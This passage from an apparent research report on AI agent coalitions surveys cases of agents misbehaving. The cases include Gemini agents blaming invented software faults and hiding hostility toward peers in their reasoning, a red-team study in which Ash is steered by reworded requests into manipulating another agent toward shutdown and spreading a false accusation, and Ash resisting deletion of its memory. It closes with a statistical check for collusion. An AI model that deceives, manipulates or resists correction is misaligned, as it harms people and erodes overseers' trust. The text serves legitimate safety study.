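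A false belief also spread through the group. The two Gemini agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, blamed many of their own mistakes on software faults, which they gave names such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". Claude agents, which were usually steadier, began to believe them and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. The belief didn't disappear at once when the project's director explained that most of the problems were user error, and agents sometimes accused the staff of misleading them. Conformity might turn a group against an innocent member in the same way, though here the group blamed the staff and the software.

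Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to resent the other agents during a competitive task. It congratulated the leaders in the chat, but the reasoning shown to viewers contained a description of them as "smug bastards" and a vow to get them. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model rewrites this reasoning before viewers see it, so the hostility may have come from the rewriting. They don't report that Gemini did anything to the other agents, or that any agent was excluded. Their article is two enthusiasts' selection of memorable episodes, so it can't be used to estimate how common such behavior was.

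In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to email, a chat server and lasting memory, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents were following instructions when they took their worst actions. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a written constitution that the researcher could edit later, then planted orders in it. Ash followed them, sending emails meant to manipulate another agent into shutting down and removing people on a planted ban list from the chat server. It refused about half of these instructions at first, but eventually complied each time after the researcher reworded them. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it to spread a false accusation against a named person, and it emailed its contacts.

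These cases show that one person can turn an agent against others, but not what agents would do without such a person. In more ordinary work, the agents tended to help each other. A researcher asked one agent to teach another how to download scientific papers. When the hosting website blocked the second agent's download, the two agents tried alternatives until a different link worked, though nobody had told them how to solve the problem together.

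Two agents also worked together against someone they correctly suspected. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had stolen the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the email and discussed it with each other. They then checked the claim by asking the account that the email said was stolen. Because they agreed with each other, they were confident in a check that couldn't have detected a real theft. Two agents might confirm each other's suspicion of an innocent peer in the same way.

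One agent, Ash, came close to being driven out after it named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of the researchers rejected its apologies and kept demanding more, until Ash agreed to delete information from its memory and leave the server. Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, even when another agent argued that losing its memory would not amount to death. Ash's owner then told it to stay. Ash had done something wrong, but the demands went well beyond repairing the harm. However, the demands came from a human, and a single argument from another agent isn't evidence of a coalition.

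### Whether any team has turned on an innocent peer

None of these deployment or experimental records shows an unprompted coalition of agents against an innocent peer. Anthropic says that behaviour it saw in real use inspired its codebase experiment, but doesn't describe the behaviour. The closest case is the pressure on volunteers in the OpenAI incident, which happened during a test whose design gave the agents a shared reason to cheat.

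This is only modest evidence that such coalitions are rare, because hardly anyone has looked for them. The investigations concentrated on harm to outside companies, cheating and security failures, which are much easier to notice than a quiet alliance would be. If the tester and the writer agreed to reject the programmer's work and gave a plausible technical reason each time, their messages on the team's forum would look like ordinary quality control.

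A company could look for this in its records by checking which rejected work was sound. Suppose the tester and the writer each wrongly reject 10% of the sound work they review. If their mistakes are independent, they will both reject about 1% of it (0.1 × 0.1). Two agents on the same model would probably make the same mistake more often, but the rate should be similar for all authors whose work is similar in kind and difficulty. If both rejected 8% of the programmer's sound work and 1% of the researcher's, the company should read the tester's and writer's private messages and resubmit some of the programmer's work under the researcher's name.
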